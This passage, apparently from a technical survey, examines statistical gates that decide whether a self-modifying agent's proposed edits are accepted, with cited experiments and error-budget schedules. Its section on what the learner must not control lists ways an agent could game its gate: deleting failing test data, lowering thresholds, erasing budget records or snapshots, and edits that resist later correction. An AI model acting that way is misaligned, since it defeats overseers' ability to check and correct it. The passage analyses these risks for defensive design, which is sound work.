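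Comparing the outputs themselves could be misleading. Suppose an agent always wrote a date as "7 October" and now always writes "October 7", and both are acceptable. The KL divergence of the new outputs from the old ones is infinite, because the old agent never produced the new form, but the reward has not changed.

This average can hide harm to a small group of tasks. For example, a limit of 0.01 would allow an average change of 0.5 in a group that made up 2% of these tasks.

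The rule can also stop learning altogether, because the gain on failed tasks must exceed the largest permitted loss on the others. Suppose the agent either solves or fails each task, and the largest permitted loss is 0.05. Once the agent fails fewer than about 4.8% of its tasks, even fixing every failure would not gain enough to pass. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule that subtracts the candidate's measured losses, with an allowance for error, instead of the largest permitted loss. This removes the barrier, but the gate needs more test runs as the possible gains get smaller.

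Their experiment used DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. The gate accepted only two of 288 attempts to produce a useful edit. The researchers then ran the agents on other tasks and estimated that 26% to 39% of the attempts had met the target, depending on how the agent generated them, but these estimates are very uncertain. The target was also weak, since it allowed an average change of 0.50 on previously successful tasks in return for a contribution of just 0.05 from failed ones.

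The evidence was stronger for one refused edit, where further runs supported an overall gain of at least 0.056 on the additional tasks, with 95% confidence. The original test had estimated a contribution of 0.146 from failed tasks. But with only 48 validation tasks, the lower bound was 0.038, below the 0.05 the gate required, so the gate rejected a real improvement for lack of evidence.

### When proposals respond to the gate

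An agent that sees the gate's decisions can use them to design its next edit. Cai and colleagues limit the chance of error at each step and add up these limits. Their proof allows each proposed edit to depend on earlier decisions. However, the gate must collect new reference data after adopting an edit, because the edited agent may fail on different tasks.

The main proof also assumes that users bring the same mix of tasks whichever version they get, but users may bring harder spreadsheets to an agent that gets better at them. Cai and colleagues give a correction for this, but the operator must bound the effect of the change before deploying the new version. Their experiment tested separate decisions, so it doesn't show whether the guarantee holds over a long series of edits.

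Sengupta tries to include the effect of an edit on later tasks in the gate itself. The gate runs both versions on the same tasks with matching random seeds and accepts the candidate if

lower bound on gain − sW ≥ −tolerance

W measures the difference between the two sets of rewards. When both sets have the same number of runs, the gate sorts each from lowest to highest and averages the gaps between corresponding rewards. The number s represents how strongly conditions respond to changes in the agent. If the lower bound on the gain is 0.06, s is 0.5 and W is 0.10, the result is 0.06 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.01, so the edit passes even with zero tolerance. But the operator has to choose s, because no estimate of it has a guarantee that holds while the system runs. A positive tolerance also allows slightly harmful edits, which makes creep possible again.

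The gate gives test number k an error share of

δ/[3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1)]

The first test gets about 61% of the total budget and the tenth about 0.5%. After roughly 50 tests, the shares are larger than under the δ/[k(k + 1)] schedule described earlier. The shares shrink slowly enough that Scrivens's theorem does not rule out accepting an unlimited number of safe updates.

Each of these statistical tools has a published proof, but it is still a conjecture that they work together for an agent that writes its own proposals. Moser and colleagues' result also means that no fully automatic gate can judge every possible program correctly.

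When this gate was used on its own, it accepted no edits. The agent still solved 36 of 52 programming problems, compared with 29 for a control with all the learning algorithms switched off. Sengupta attributes the difference to chance. If so, chance can produce a gap of seven problems, more than the gain of five that he credits to the full system. The system can also keep solutions found by rejected versions, which may have helped here. One run per setting is too few to tell these explanations apart.

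A simpler gate in the same system tested repairs directly. About half of the proposed code changes failed to apply, and an obvious remedy was to remove the plus and minus signs that mark changed lines. The gate tried this on 34 recorded failures and rejected it because it fixed none of them. A different repair raised the success rate from 33% to 50% in one case, so the gate adopted it there. It rejected the same kind of repair in another case, where the rate stayed at 83%. These are single examples, but they show how a quick test can replace guessing what an edit will do.

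### What the learner must not control

All these guarantees assume that the learner cannot edit the evidence or the gate. An agent that could do so might undermine the test in several ways:

| If the agent can edit | It can |
|---|---|
| The test data | Remove examples that it gets wrong |
| The decision rule | Lower the required improvement |
| The budget record | Erase earlier tests and reuse the largest error share |
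| The history and snapshots | Delete evidence of a fault, or the version needed to undo it |

If an operator asks an agent to make testing faster, the agent may delete the slowest tests without intending to deceive anyone.

Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that chooses edits for their immediate benefit may have a reason to weaken its gate. Letting the gate approve changes to itself is safe only if each new version keeps the original limits, and they do not claim to know how to ensure this. It is simpler to run the gate as a separate program that only the operator can change.

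The agent should not be able to read the hidden test answers. In Sengupta's programming experiments, the agent writes its own tests from the description of a bug and keeps only those that fail on the unrepaired code. It uses these tests to guide its work. The official tests run once, at the end. A poor test may lead the agent to the wrong solution, but it cannot change how the official tests score that solution.

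The computer's permissions have to enforce this separation. Krentsel and colleagues prove that Exo preserves its history if every change to protected data goes through the core, but Exo's development configuration gives broad write access and does not enforce that restriction. An operator who used this configuration for a live agent would lose the protection.

The gate still has to change when the tasks change. Krentsel and colleagues suggest letting the agent propose new tests as failures appear, but requiring independent approval for changes to the acceptance criteria.

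### Keeping the system teachable

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property* (2026) argues that the property that must be preserved is teachability, meaning that new evidence or corrections can still change what the system does.

An edit can improve an agent's test score and still leave it less able to learn or improve later. If an edit makes the mail agent more accurate by having it treat its saved rules as final, even when users correct it, the edit may pass every current test. But when a new scam appears, the agent will keep making the same mistake. Cai and colleagues construct a mathematical example in which a successful first edit leaves the agent with no chance of generating another acceptable one. The capacity limit that Wang and colleagues propose also protects the ability to learn from limited evidence, rather than a particular level of performance.

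A gate could test teachability directly by letting copies of the incumbent and the candidate learn from the same 50 labelled examples of a new scam and comparing how much each improves on other examples. It would then discard the copies. This would measure only how well the candidate learns that kind of lesson, so the operator would need to vary the lessons and keep them hidden from the agent.

Teachability alone would not make the agent safe. A teachable agent can still delete important mail before anyone corrects it, and an attacker can teach it harmful behaviour. The operator has to control who may correct the agent, and this control must be stricter if the agent accepts corrections more readily.

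An agent that has stopped learning may also be recoverable. If the core still holds an earlier executor, the operator can restore it without the current agent's cooperation. But someone must notice the problem while a suitable snapshot still exists, so a loss of teachability is a good reason to refuse an edit even when rollback is available.
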